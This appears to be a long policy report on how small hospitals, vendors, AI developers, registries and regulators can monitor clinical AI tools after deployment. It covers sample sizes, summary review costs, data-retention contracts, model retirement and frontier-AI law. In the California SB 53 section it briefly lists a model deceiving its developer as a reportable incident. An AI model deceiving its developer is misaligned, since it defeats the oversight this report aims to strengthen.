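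These waiting times are optimistic. They are based on the assumptions that the hospital knows the tool's original sensitivity exactly, that sensitivity falls all at once and then stays level, and that each case is independent of the others. But 50 cases in the first year would only place the original sensitivity between roughly 69% and 91%. Someone must also identify every patient with sepsis, including those the tool missed, which means checking the records of patients who never triggered an alert. Even if all these conditions were met, the hospital would fail to detect one in five real falls in sensitivity.

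The hospital could collect cases for local validation faster by running the tool on old records before launch. Five years of records would give it 250 cases, if the vendor allows the tool to be used this way and someone can do the work. But old records cannot reveal a drop in performance that begins after launch. The hospital could also track something that needs no confirmed diagnosis, such as how often the alert fires, although a change in that number might only mean the patients have changed.

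Even a large centre has few cases in some groups when it divides up its patients. In the Stanford audit, several apparent differences rested on fewer than ten patients, and the researchers treated them as inconclusive. They could still see a very large gap among hospitalised cancer patients whose death within a year would not have surprised the doctors. Epic's model flagged 28 of 105 of these patients overall, but only 2 of the 22 who were Hispanic and recorded as "other" race. A small hospital might notice a failure that large, but it could not rule out a moderate one.

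Pooling helps most when a tool gets worse everywhere at once. If sensitivity falls to 65% at one of the twenty hospitals and stays at 80% at the rest, the pooled figure falls only to 79.25%. Detecting that change would take about 22,500 cases, or more than 22 years. The affected hospital would find the problem much sooner by looking at its own patients. If sensitivity rose at ten hospitals and fell by the same amount at the other ten, the pooled figure would not change.

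Hospitals differ in ways that affect how well a model works. Bielick and colleagues attribute most failures of predictive performance in healthcare AI to differences between the patients used for evaluation and the patients a model is later used on. Gulamali and colleagues cite research in which sepsis alerts reduced deaths in one setting and had no effect in another. Whoever runs a pool can report each hospital's figures separately or group similar hospitals together, but each figure is then based on fewer cases. Pooling is therefore better at finding faults in the product, such as a bad update, than at finding faults that arise from one hospital's patients or routines.

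### Checking text

With a general-purpose model, the problem becomes a shortage of people to read the outputs. A note-writing tool, for example, produces text at every visit, so even a small hospital may soon have thousands of notes to check.

In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), physicians took a median of about ten minutes to rate one AI summary, including the time to read the notes it summarized, which were typically about 3,000 words long. The physicians found summaries less thorough when the notes were longer.

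Rare errors take a lot of reading to find. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous error in one discharge summary in 500. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a hospital would have to check about 1,500 summaries, which would take 250 hours at ten minutes each. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would also need 18 months to produce that many, so it would have too few summaries as well as too few staff to check them.

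Readers also have to decide what counts as an error, because two different summaries of the same chart can both be good. The clinicians in the Canvas study found treatment plans especially hard to turn into scoring criteria. One said some comparisons came down to finding "a distinction without a difference". A hospital that wants a reliable score may therefore need two people to read each output, which doubles the hours spent reading.

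Software can do part of this work. Shah and colleagues report that a language model could write a set of scoring criteria for about 2 cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician. But *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that agreement between automated judges and clinicians depends on the task. It cites one study that found high agreement on clinical summaries, and another in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge that works in one hospital may not work in another, and recommends revalidating judges periodically. A small hospital would still need its own physicians to rate some outputs to check the judge, though far fewer than if physicians read everything.

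The work also grows with each new use, because each needs its own sample. Kellogg and colleagues, most of whom work at large academic institutions, consider it infeasible to monitor every measure by hand for every model. Answers can vary even within one use, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good. KFF Health News reports that a team at Mass General Brigham tested a tool that helps genetic counsellors find research and got different results when they repeated a question within a short period.

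Test results also go out of date when the supplier changes the model, because performance can change a lot. Over the first four versions of Hyperscribe that Canvas tested, engineers changed the prompts and the output structure, and the median score stayed between 83% and 84%. When they moved to newer underlying models, it rose to about 95%. A hospital that needs 15 months to gather evidence about a tool will never finish if the supplier replaces the model every year.

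### What a small hospital can still check

A small hospital can still find many faults, because many are neither rare nor subtle. If a tool makes some mistake in one output in ten, a hospital that checks 30 outputs has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes per output, the checks take five hours. If the sepsis tool's sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, the invented hospital would need only about a dozen cases to detect the drop, which it would see in three months.

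Local staff also know things that an outside evaluator does not. They know when the hospital has changed its laboratory provider, a change that can make an algorithm fail, and can see whether a summary appears where the night nurse will look for it. At Duke, clinicians who evaluated a discharge-summary task found that the tool should keep the practitioner's own wording about medicines and not calculate doses. Yeh and colleagues report that Duke then built this correction into the whole system, so it helped other departments too.

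A small hospital could make the same discovery, but it would usually have to ask the vendor to correct the problem, as in San Diego. It may also need the vendor's help to see how people use the tool. At Grande Ronde, the medical staff president wants to know how much of each AI-written note clinicians edit, because a clinician who signs every note unchanged may not be reading them. This check would be useful and take little effort if the vendor supplied the data.

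With so few hours available, a hospital would do best to spend them on the tools that could cause the most harm. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association urged the FDA to take this approach to monitoring AI medical devices and noted that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to do more.

Small hospitals can check workflow, obvious errors and fit with local practice, and it is reasonable to ask almost any hospital to spend five hours reviewing 30 charts. But if the hospital finds no mistakes in those charts, it has learned only that serious faults are probably not common there. It would still know almost nothing about rare errors, or about whether the tool works less well for a small group of its patients.

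## What can the developer of the model see and fix?

A frontier developer has plenty of cases to learn from. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use the same model to write 1,000 discharge summaries a year, and one summary in 500 contains a dangerous error. Each hospital would receive about two of these errors a year, while the developer's computers would produce about 2,000, or five or six a day. To learn from them, the developer would need permission to read the text and a way to tell which summaries were wrong.

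### What only the developer can do

The developer can test a model before any hospital relies on it, on a scale no hospital could match. OpenAI (2026) reported at the launch of ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of its chatbot for hospitals, that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 of its models' outputs in two years, compared with the 147 that the physicians in San Diego commented on. OpenAI also used its physicians' feedback in training, which could improve the model.

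The developer can also correct a fault in the model itself, while a hospital that finds the fault can only work around it. If a model drops facts from long inputs, for example, a better version can solve the problem for every hospital that moves to it. But if the new version has a new fault, all those hospitals get that too.

But the developer does not control everything that goes wrong in a product. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues distinguish tests of the base model, which a developer can standardise, from tests of a product, which depend entirely on how people use it. OpenAI's tests could not have revealed the problem with Epic's single prompt. The traffic would not have shown everything either, because Epic's tool sent the model only the notes that a physician had picked.

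The developer also rarely learns what happened to the patient. If a wrong dose in a discharge summary leads to a readmission two weeks later, only the hospital records it. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues hope that monitoring will eventually include health outcomes, but they warn that this may be prevented by organisations storing their data separately.

### How health-privacy contracts limit the developer's view

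In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how hospitals share patient information. A hospital that passes identifiable records to an outside firm for work on its behalf needs a contract called a business associate agreement. OpenAI's terms show how such contracts narrow the developer's view:

1. The hospital often signs with a product vendor, and the vendor signs with the developer. Under OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, OpenAI is then the vendor's subcontractor, and the contract gives it no direct link to the hospital.
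2. OpenAI may use patient information to provide the service, meet legal duties and manage its own business. OpenAI's *Business Terms* rule out using customers' content to develop or improve its services.
3. A vendor that sends patient information through OpenAI's API (the connection that lets other firms' software use the model) normally needs special retention settings. Under the strictest, zero data retention, OpenAI keeps neither the prompt nor the response after processing.
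4. Customers may not put patient information in a request for technical support, even in a screenshot, according to OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026).
5. OpenAI must report incidents to the customer, but only breaches of privacy or security. The addendum creates no similar duty for clinical errors.

These terms would have made it hard to investigate the San Diego summary that changed "severe" aortic stenosis to "moderate". The hospital could not have attached the cardiology note or the summary to a support request. Under zero data retention, OpenAI could not have looked up the original exchange either. Someone at the hospital or at Epic would have had to reproduce the error with an invented patient, and a small hospital may have nobody to do that.

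Some of these limits are commercial choices, not requirements of privacy law. HIPAA lets hospitals share records much more freely once they have removed the details that identify patients, although removing them from free-text notes takes work. A hospital, vendor and developer could therefore agree on a different arrangement for cases of suspected harm.

How much the developer can see also depends on how the hospital reaches the model:

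| Route to the model | Where the conversations stay | Main limit on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | OpenAI keeps no copy | Automated checks return only limited safety signals |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | With OpenAI until the contract ends, unless the customer deletes them or sets a shorter period | OpenAI may not train its models on them |
| OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure | With Microsoft | OpenAI has no access |
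| Anthropic's newest models through its own health-ready API | With Anthropic, normally for 30 days | Staff cannot read them by default |
| Anthropic's newest models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud | With the cloud company | Anthropic does not store them |

Duke's Scout assistant uses OpenAI's model through Microsoft Azure. According to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a forum answer by a Microsoft employee, Microsoft keeps prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse and does not give OpenAI access to them. Duke's own logs therefore give it a record of Scout's use that OpenAI lacks.

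OpenAI already stores conversations from ChatGPT for Healthcare, and the main obstacle is what it may do with them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has started to keep more data. Since June 2026 it has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, listed in its *Covered Models*, with a temporary exemption for some customers. Hospitals can use these models with patient information under the set-ups in Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*. But Anthropic keeps the data to look for misuse, such as cyberattacks spread over many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits human review to a small group of approved staff, for example after an automated system has flagged the content. Thirty days is also too short to connect many errors with their effects, since a missed cancer may take months to be discovered.

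### What automated analysis can still find

Software can examine conversations that the developer's staff never read. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related conversations (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem but does not see the text. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more with OpenAI.

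Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological weapons, and the flags go directly to the customer's staff. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 large customers, including banks, but a critical access hospital may have nobody free to investigate the flags.

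Neither company lists clinical errors among the problems these systems look for, but the same design could probably count some of them. A second language model could compare each summary with its source notes, and the developer could receive only the number of apparent errors for each product and version. This method could have caught the change from "severe" to "moderate" and the missing kidney transplant work-up, because in both cases the correct information was in a note that the tool had summarised. It could not detect that a fact was missing from the input or that the original note was wrong.

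If this automated judge caught every dangerous error but wrongly flagged 1% of good summaries, it would raise about 2,000 correct flags and 10,000 false ones across the million summaries in the example above. A physician would still have to sort them.

These raw counts could be enough to detect a change. If a new version doubled the rate of dangerous errors from one in 500 summaries to one in 250, the share of flagged summaries would rise from about 1.2% to 1.4%. Detecting that rise takes about 25,000 summaries, by the formula used earlier for the sepsis tool. A single hospital would need 25 years to produce that many, while the 1,000 hospitals together would need nine days. This works only if the judge's error rate stays the same, which someone would have to check whenever the model or the style of the notes changed.

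Other methods show how people use a model but not whether its answers were right. Anthropic's Clio, published in December 2024, uses a language model to group conversations by topic and shows analysts only descriptions of groups large enough to hide individuals. A tool like this could reveal that nurses had begun using a note-writing product to ask about drug doses. The developer and the vendor would then know to test its answers to those questions next.

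### What the terms leave to the customer

OpenAI's addendum requires the customer to "test the Services for accuracy in Customer's use cases" before or while using them in healthcare. It sets no minimum number of cases and no pass mark. The duty falls on whoever signs with OpenAI. A vendor that signs must test the product, tell the hospital about its limitations, and ensure that only qualified people at the hospital use the output. A small hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare directly must do the testing itself. These terms come from the version coded 111124, which is apparently from November 2024 and may no longer be the latest.

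A small hospital that buys from the frontier developer may do more of the checking itself than one that buys a finished product from a vendor. Under OpenAI's 2026 guide, the hospital is also responsible for monitoring how its staff use the service.

Anthropic relies more on human review. Its *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to meaningfully review a medical recommendation before anyone acts on it, and that person remains responsible for its accuracy. The patient must also be told that AI was involved. The policy lists diagnosis, treatment and the interpretation of symptoms or test results as medical uses. A plain chart summary may fall outside that list, even though a fact missing from a summary can lead to the wrong treatment.

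Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on 11 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*). The announcement gave results on tests of medical calculation and of simulated tasks in patient records, but no advice on testing the product locally. Anthropic invites users to report inaccurate or harmful outputs by email or with a thumbs-down button. However, when a hospital applies the settings that bring the programming assistant Claude Code and the desktop agent Cowork under its health contract with Anthropic, Anthropic turns off feedback, ratings and bug reports in both. This keeps patient information from leaving the hospital by accident, but it also removes a simple way to report faults.

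Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues at Google come closest to proposing joint work. They want clinical and development teams to set each product's passing thresholds together, according to its risks, and want monitoring results to influence the next version of the model. But this is a proposal in a research paper, and it gives a hospital no contractual right to help set the thresholds or influence the next version.

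### When the developer replaces a model

The developer's greatest power over a product that already works is its control of model versions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. Its own list does not always match the six-month promise. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later.

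Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Claude Opus 4.5 was the latest model when Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare. On 23 November 2026, the company gave notice that it would retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, a little over a year after that launch.

Both companies advise customers to test the replacement on their own tasks, and neither promises to do this for them. In 60 days, a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would produce about 164 discharge summaries. Reading them all would take 27 hours and give the hospital a 96% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that occurs once in 50 summaries. For an error that occurs once in 500, the chance would be 28%. The hospital could improve these odds by running the new model on old charts, if the vendor allowed it.

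The hospital may not receive the notice. OpenAI and Anthropic email the customers that use a model, so when a product vendor holds the account, the email goes to the vendor. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves, because Amazon and Google set their own dates for some services.

A developer can retire a model from its finished products sooner than from its API. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It will keep the model in the API until April 2027. A vendor that uses the API can test a replacement in that extra time before switching its hospitals over.

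OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep an old model. This might suit a large vendor, but a critical access hospital probably could not afford it.

### OpenAI and Penda Health

One developer, OpenAI, has helped a provider with far less money than a US health system evaluate a tool in use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by staff of OpenAI and Penda Health, reports a study at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, run by Penda, a social enterprise that provides primary and urgent care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal required the clinician to look at the advice before going on, but the clinician still made the decision.

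Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers estimated that using it throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

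The evidence on patients' health was weaker. When Penda followed up with patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. PATH, a global health non-profit, later set up a randomised trial at Penda to measure patient outcomes directly.

Penda did the routine monitoring itself. Its staff tracked the share of visits that clinicians ended with a red warning unresolved, coached clinicians, and used peer champions to encourage them to act on the warnings. In the group with the tool, that share fell from 35–40% to about 20%. OpenAI's physicians could not have produced this change by testing the model in advance, because the change depended on what clinicians did with the advice.

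The study shows that a developer and a provider with modest means can run a large evaluation together. But Penda was unusually well prepared, since it had its own electronic records and a quality team and had already tried decision trees and an earlier AI assistant. A rural hospital without such a team would need someone else to do Penda's part. The study also tested only one version of the tool, and OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o in its API in January 2027. Whoever changes the model will have to test whether the benefit remains.

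### What frontier-AI law requires

Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI developers directly, mostly because of risks much larger than an error in a discharge summary. Separate rules cover medical products and the hospitals that use them.

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, publish a summary of the model's training data, and have a copyright policy. It must also give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This information could help a record-system vendor, or a hospital like Duke that builds its own tool. The article does not entitle a hospital that only uses a finished product to the same information.

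Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. These providers must test the models, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or to serious harm to a person's health. If a patient died from a drug because a summary omitted an allergy, the case would seem to qualify, but not if a clinician caught the mistake in time. A developer might argue that Article 55 concerns only harm on a much larger scale.

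The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they have ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to health, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved. A developer with no access to the text or the outcome may never become aware of this. The code also asks developers to make it easier for product firms and users to report incidents to them.

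California's SB 53 uses a much narrower test. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include theft or loss of control of a model that leads to injury, a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without human oversight. An ordinary clinical error does not qualify. Even a faulty update that led to 60 deaths across many hospitals would probably not meet the definition, because it would not arise in any of those ways.

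New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's definitions closely but gives developers 72 hours to report rather than California's usual 15 days.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Error caught before harm | Error that kills one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Duties in force since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Not reportable | Probably reportable, if the developer learns of it |
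| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not reportable | Not reportable |

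## Can a vendor, network or public body do the checking for small hospitals?

Almost any intermediary between the frontier developer and a small hospital could provide the hospital with expertise or software. Only those that collect data from many hospitals can also make up for the small hospital's shortage of cases.

| Intermediary | Whose patients supply the cases | Who pays | Status in December 2026 |
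|---|---|---|---|
| EHR or product vendor | The hospital's own, or those of all the vendor's customers | The vendor, and through its prices the customers | Free monitoring software from Epic |
| Larger health system | Mostly the larger system's own | The larger system or its affiliates | In use at some rural hospitals |
| Learning network | Each member's own | Members, grants or government | Pilot stage |
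| Specialty registry | Those of all participating hospitals | Participating hospitals | One running, for 12 uses of imaging AI |
| Independent laboratory | Those of hospitals that supply test data | Never settled | Main US plan dropped in 2025 |
| Public purchaser | People in the public programme | Taxpayers | One Medicare pilot, in six states |

### Vendors that sell both the product and the test

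In 2024 Epic released seismometer, free software that helps hospitals test predictive models on their own patients. Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) describes a dashboard that staff can filter by patient group. The software also collects and maps the data automatically. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* reports that Epic's Seth Hain called this the slowest part of validation and said hospitals would no longer need data scientists to do it. This Week Health's *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models* reports that the University of Michigan's health system has used seismometer to validate its sepsis model.

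Seismometer could save many hours, but most of the work would remain, because processing and analysing data took less than half of the hours in the Stanford audit. The tool also works on one hospital's patients at a time, so it doesn't help a hospital that has too few cases. Duke and the University of Wisconsin were the first sites to plan a study of it, and their experience would provide little evidence of how a critical access hospital would manage.

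The 2024 version of Epic's open-source testing tool did not test generative AI, according to Sunknowledge's *Epic Launches Open-Source Tool for AI Model Testing in Healthcare*. Epic now publishes a separate package, evaluation-instruments, which appears to be meant for generated text.

A vendor can help more by testing the product once for all its customers. Canvas Medical's evaluation of its note-writing tool cost about $117,000 in clinicians' time and computing. For a vendor with 500 customers, that would be $234 per customer, and the test would be far bigger than any of them could run.

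If the vendor does the checking, it is judging its own product. Epic's first sepsis model appeared to perform well under Epic's definition of sepsis but much worse under Michigan's. Publishing the code, as Epic has with seismometer, lets outsiders check the calculations. But someone still has to decide what counts as a case, and a small hospital will probably accept the vendor's definition.

The same conflict exists in imaging. Aidoc sells AI that checks scans for urgent findings, and its products run in nearly 2,000 hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). It will supply the Diagnostic AI Consortium, a new group of hospitals, with both the AI products to study and the system that monitors them. The consortium expects its first results in 2027. They will be more convincing if members let an outside team recalculate them from the original data.

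### Larger health systems and learning networks

A larger health system can evaluate a product and let its affiliates rely on the result, as the University of Iowa does for Iowa Specialty Hospital. The affiliate gets advice from people who have used the product on real patients. But the larger system tested the product on its own patients, and an alert setting that suits a university hospital may not suit a rural one.

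The larger systems also have limited capacity. Brian Anderson leads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that develops guidance on AI in healthcare. He described a conversation with one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. A hospital in that position has little reason to oversee its neighbours' tools unless somebody pays it. Its interests may also differ from theirs, because a host saves money when every affiliate uses the same products, even if those products don't suit them all.

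Learning networks try to spread expertise among hospitals that have no such host. The Health AI Partnership, a collaboration of health systems and other organisations, has begun piloting what Gulamali and colleagues call a hub-and-spoke network, in which a coordinating centre connects a small hospital, the spoke, with hubs that have the skills it needs. A community hospital that wanted a sepsis tool might get help from a health system that already runs one, and legal advice from a law firm. The hubs could help the hospital choose a product, validate it locally and monitor it afterwards.

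Gulamali and colleagues base their case on earlier federal programmes. From 2010 the government paid for regional centres that helped small and rural practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participants had adopted all or part of such a system, compared with 58% of non-participants. Practices that signed up were presumably keener on electronic records to begin with, so the centres' help can't explain the whole difference. Federal telehealth centres are an even weaker precedent, because their growth coincided with the pandemic and new Medicare payments for remote visits.

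A practice adopts electronic records once, but AI monitoring is ongoing. The federal grant for telehealth centres of excellence was $16.25 million over five years, or $3.25 million a year. That may be about what Anderson's unnamed hospital was spending on its own few models. A national network would need a much bigger budget or much cheaper methods.

The people proposing the network also have an interest in it. Gulamali's co-authors include staff of Epic and of two large law firms, DLA Piper and Baker McKenzie, and the proposed network would have paid hubs, which could include vendors and law firms. The advice may still be good, but a small hospital might reasonably ask whether a hub should judge a product it sells.

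Microsoft and a group of mostly large health systems announced a second network, the Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network (TRAIN), in March 2024. They planned to share methods and tools for measuring results, and to reach smaller providers through two partner organisations, OCHIN and TruBridge. TRAIN has a similar problem, because Microsoft sells AI to many of the same hospitals.

Other groups offer written guidance. The Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit, has published lists of the minimum data a hospital needs to monitor generative and predictive AI. *The Missing Middle of Healthcare AI*, by three of its staff, Bam, Kappen and Goldsack, acknowledges that smaller settings are "often left to figure it out on their own". With these lists, a hospital doesn't have to devise its own measures, but someone still has to collect the data.

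### A registry for imaging AI

Radiology already has pooled monitoring. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for US radiologists, runs a registry called Assess-AI. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* and Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, explain how it works:

1. The hospital installs free software that gathers each AI result, the radiologist's report, details of the scan and some facts about the patient.
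2. The hospital removes identifying details, with tools that ACR supplies, and sends the rest to the registry.
3. A language model reads the report and answers a fixed question, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain.
4. The registry compares this answer with the AI result. It shows the hospital its rate of agreement next to the national rate and the rate at similar facilities, including other rural ones.
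5. Local staff open the cases in which the two disagree and try to find out why.

A practice with no more than five imaging locations and five radiologists pays $1,500 for Assess-AI, plus a one-off $500 if it is new to ACR's registries. Almost any hospital can afford that. Hospitals will probably spend more on the staff time needed to connect their systems and review disagreements. The imaging company Blackford has built a link that submits the data automatically, but demonstrated it with simulated data, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Blackford partners with the American College of Radiology’s Assess-AI Registry*. Thousands of imaging facilities already send data to ACR's older registries and could use some of that existing setup to join. It is not clear how many small hospitals have joined.

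Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, pooled 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices over six months to study Aidoc's tool for detecting bleeding in the brain. The tool flagged about 4% of the scans. At that rate, a hospital that does 1,000 head scans a year would have about 40 flagged scans, too few to reveal a modest change in accuracy.

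The method depends on how well a language model reads the reports. ACR calls the model's answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has confirmed them. In *A Multi-Agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that several open-source models together gave more consistent and reliable answers than one alone. Three models did about as well as nine, so this safeguard need not be expensive.

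The registry measures whether the AI agrees with the radiologist, not whether it is correct, and better reading cannot fix that. If the AI misses a small bleed and the radiologist misses it too, perhaps because the AI raised no alarm, the registry counts the case as a success. ACR is also not neutral. It sells the service, it employs two of the three authors on the article by Coombs and colleagues, and its members write the reports it uses to judge the AI.

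Assess-AI covers 12 uses, according to ACR's 2026 list, including collapsed lungs, neck fractures and breast density. Each has a narrow answer that a radiologist would normally record anyway. Most products built on general-purpose models have no such record to check against. For example, nobody routinely writes a second, independent summary of a patient's chart, so a registry for chart summaries would have to pay clinicians to check a sample, or rely on a language model to compare each summary with its source notes.

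### The laboratories that did not open

At the end of 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to test AI products independently before hospitals bought them. Anderson had in mind about 30 labs, with data from different regions and populations. A small hospital could then have read a product's results without testing anything itself.

CHAI never settled some basic questions about the plan. When about 80 people from its member organisations met to discuss it in October 2024, they were still asking who would pay for the tests and how under-resourced hospitals would see the results. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year. According to Fierce Healthcare, the plan collapsed early in 2025. Anderson said hospitals turned out to want help with monitoring after deployment more than tests before purchase, and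 he now regards the labs as a misstep.

BeeKeeper AI came closest to providing a lab. The company lets vendors run heart-failure algorithms in a secure environment on patient data from two medical schools, Icahn in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* later credited CHAI with two certified labs, so the trade press seems to have been unsure what had opened. A rural hospital could learn something from results in New York and Atlanta, but it would still not know whether its own patients were similar enough for those results to apply.

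Republicans in Congress had opposed the labs from early on. According to Gizmodo, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said at a May 2024 hearing that the labs showed signs of "attempt at regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would end up controlling its own regulator. Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* reports that four Republican members later asked the federal health department (HHS) to withdraw its support.

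The Trump administration went further in October 2025. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA head Marty Makary wrote that HHS would not let CHAI or any similar group act as an unofficial regulator, and would not "force taxpayers to fund assurance labs". O'Neill called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join. Anderson replied that its 3,000 members included startups and smaller providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups*. Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members of CHAI, left soon afterwards.

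The concern that labs would entrench large vendors is partly justified. Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic were prominent in CHAI, and a test that costs the same for every product is harder for a small company to afford. CHAI's founding health systems pledged $1.25 million, but one startup told Fierce Healthcare that some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a fee. That arrangement would have given CHAI a financial interest in the success of companies it was vetting.

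But the absence of labs also favours large vendors. Bam and colleagues note that each sale now involves its own negotiation over what the vendor must prove. A small hospital without the staff to negotiate will tend to buy whatever its EHR vendor offers. A shared test, with public funding and a board that vendors do not control, could let an unknown company show that its product is better.

Federal hostility makes such funding unlikely for now, although CHAI's labs had already failed for lack of money and demand. CHAI moved to approving companies that help hospitals manage their AI. In February 2026 one of these companies said CHAI had told them to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. The programme now has a broader set of partners, and CHAI has workgroups on note summaries and on tools that draft notes from recorded visits. The workgroups may produce useful guidance, but this would not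 replace product testing. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a smaller laboratory, limited to predictive AI for cardiovascular and related diseases.

### PACS-AI in Canada

Hospitals can also share monitoring software while keeping their data on site. PACS-AI is an open-source platform that runs imaging models inside a hospital, shows the results in the viewer clinicians use for scans, and records their ratings of each model version. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that six Canadian institutions have installed it. Most are large centres, and one, Polytechnique Montréal, is an engineering school. Only the heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa use the platform in live care, while the other four mainly run it on old scans.

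Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the Montreal Heart Institute ran three models on 413 X-ray studies of the heart's arteries, which produced 607 jobs. Of these, 92 failed, all because the study contained no suitable images for the model to read, a problem that a more accurate model would not have fixed. Kadoury and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the infrastructure that delivers scans to the models, displays results and records what happened.

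Clinicians in Montreal rated 14.9% of the reports over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of the 638 ratings were positive. The most common complaint, in 41 of the 140 negative ratings, was that the model had missed something clinically relevant. Kadoury and colleagues warn that these ratings do not measure accuracy, because clinicians looked more often at cases that the system had flagged or that they disagreed with.

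The team also audited every model before clinicians could see its results. Some models had missing files, and one had a description that named the wrong type of scan. A central team could do this audit once on behalf of all the hospitals on the platform. The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients' data but clinicians do not see its output.

A small hospital would get the PACS-AI software free but would need its own connection to the image archive and a graphics processor with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. It would also remain legally responsible for privacy and security. Each hospital's data stay on site, so PACS-AI does not by itself pool cases across hospitals. Its developers wrote the report on its performance. Robert Avram, who conceived the platform, holds shares in health companies and has a pending patent application on the automated analysis of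 heart-artery images.

When a clinician redraws an outline that a model has drawn on a scan, PACS-AI logs the change, which is more informative than a thumbs-down. This feature would be worth copying in products that write text. A note-writing product, for example, could log clinicians' edits, which is what the medical staff president at Grande Ronde wanted to see.

### Medicare as purchaser and monitor

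Since 1 January 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has run a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors in six states who want to be sure that Medicare will pay must ask for approval before giving any of 13 kinds of treatment, such as steroid injections in the spine. Six technology companies, one per state, use AI to review the requests. The pilot shows how well a public agency can supervise several AI vendors at once, although it does not monitor hospitals' own AI tools.

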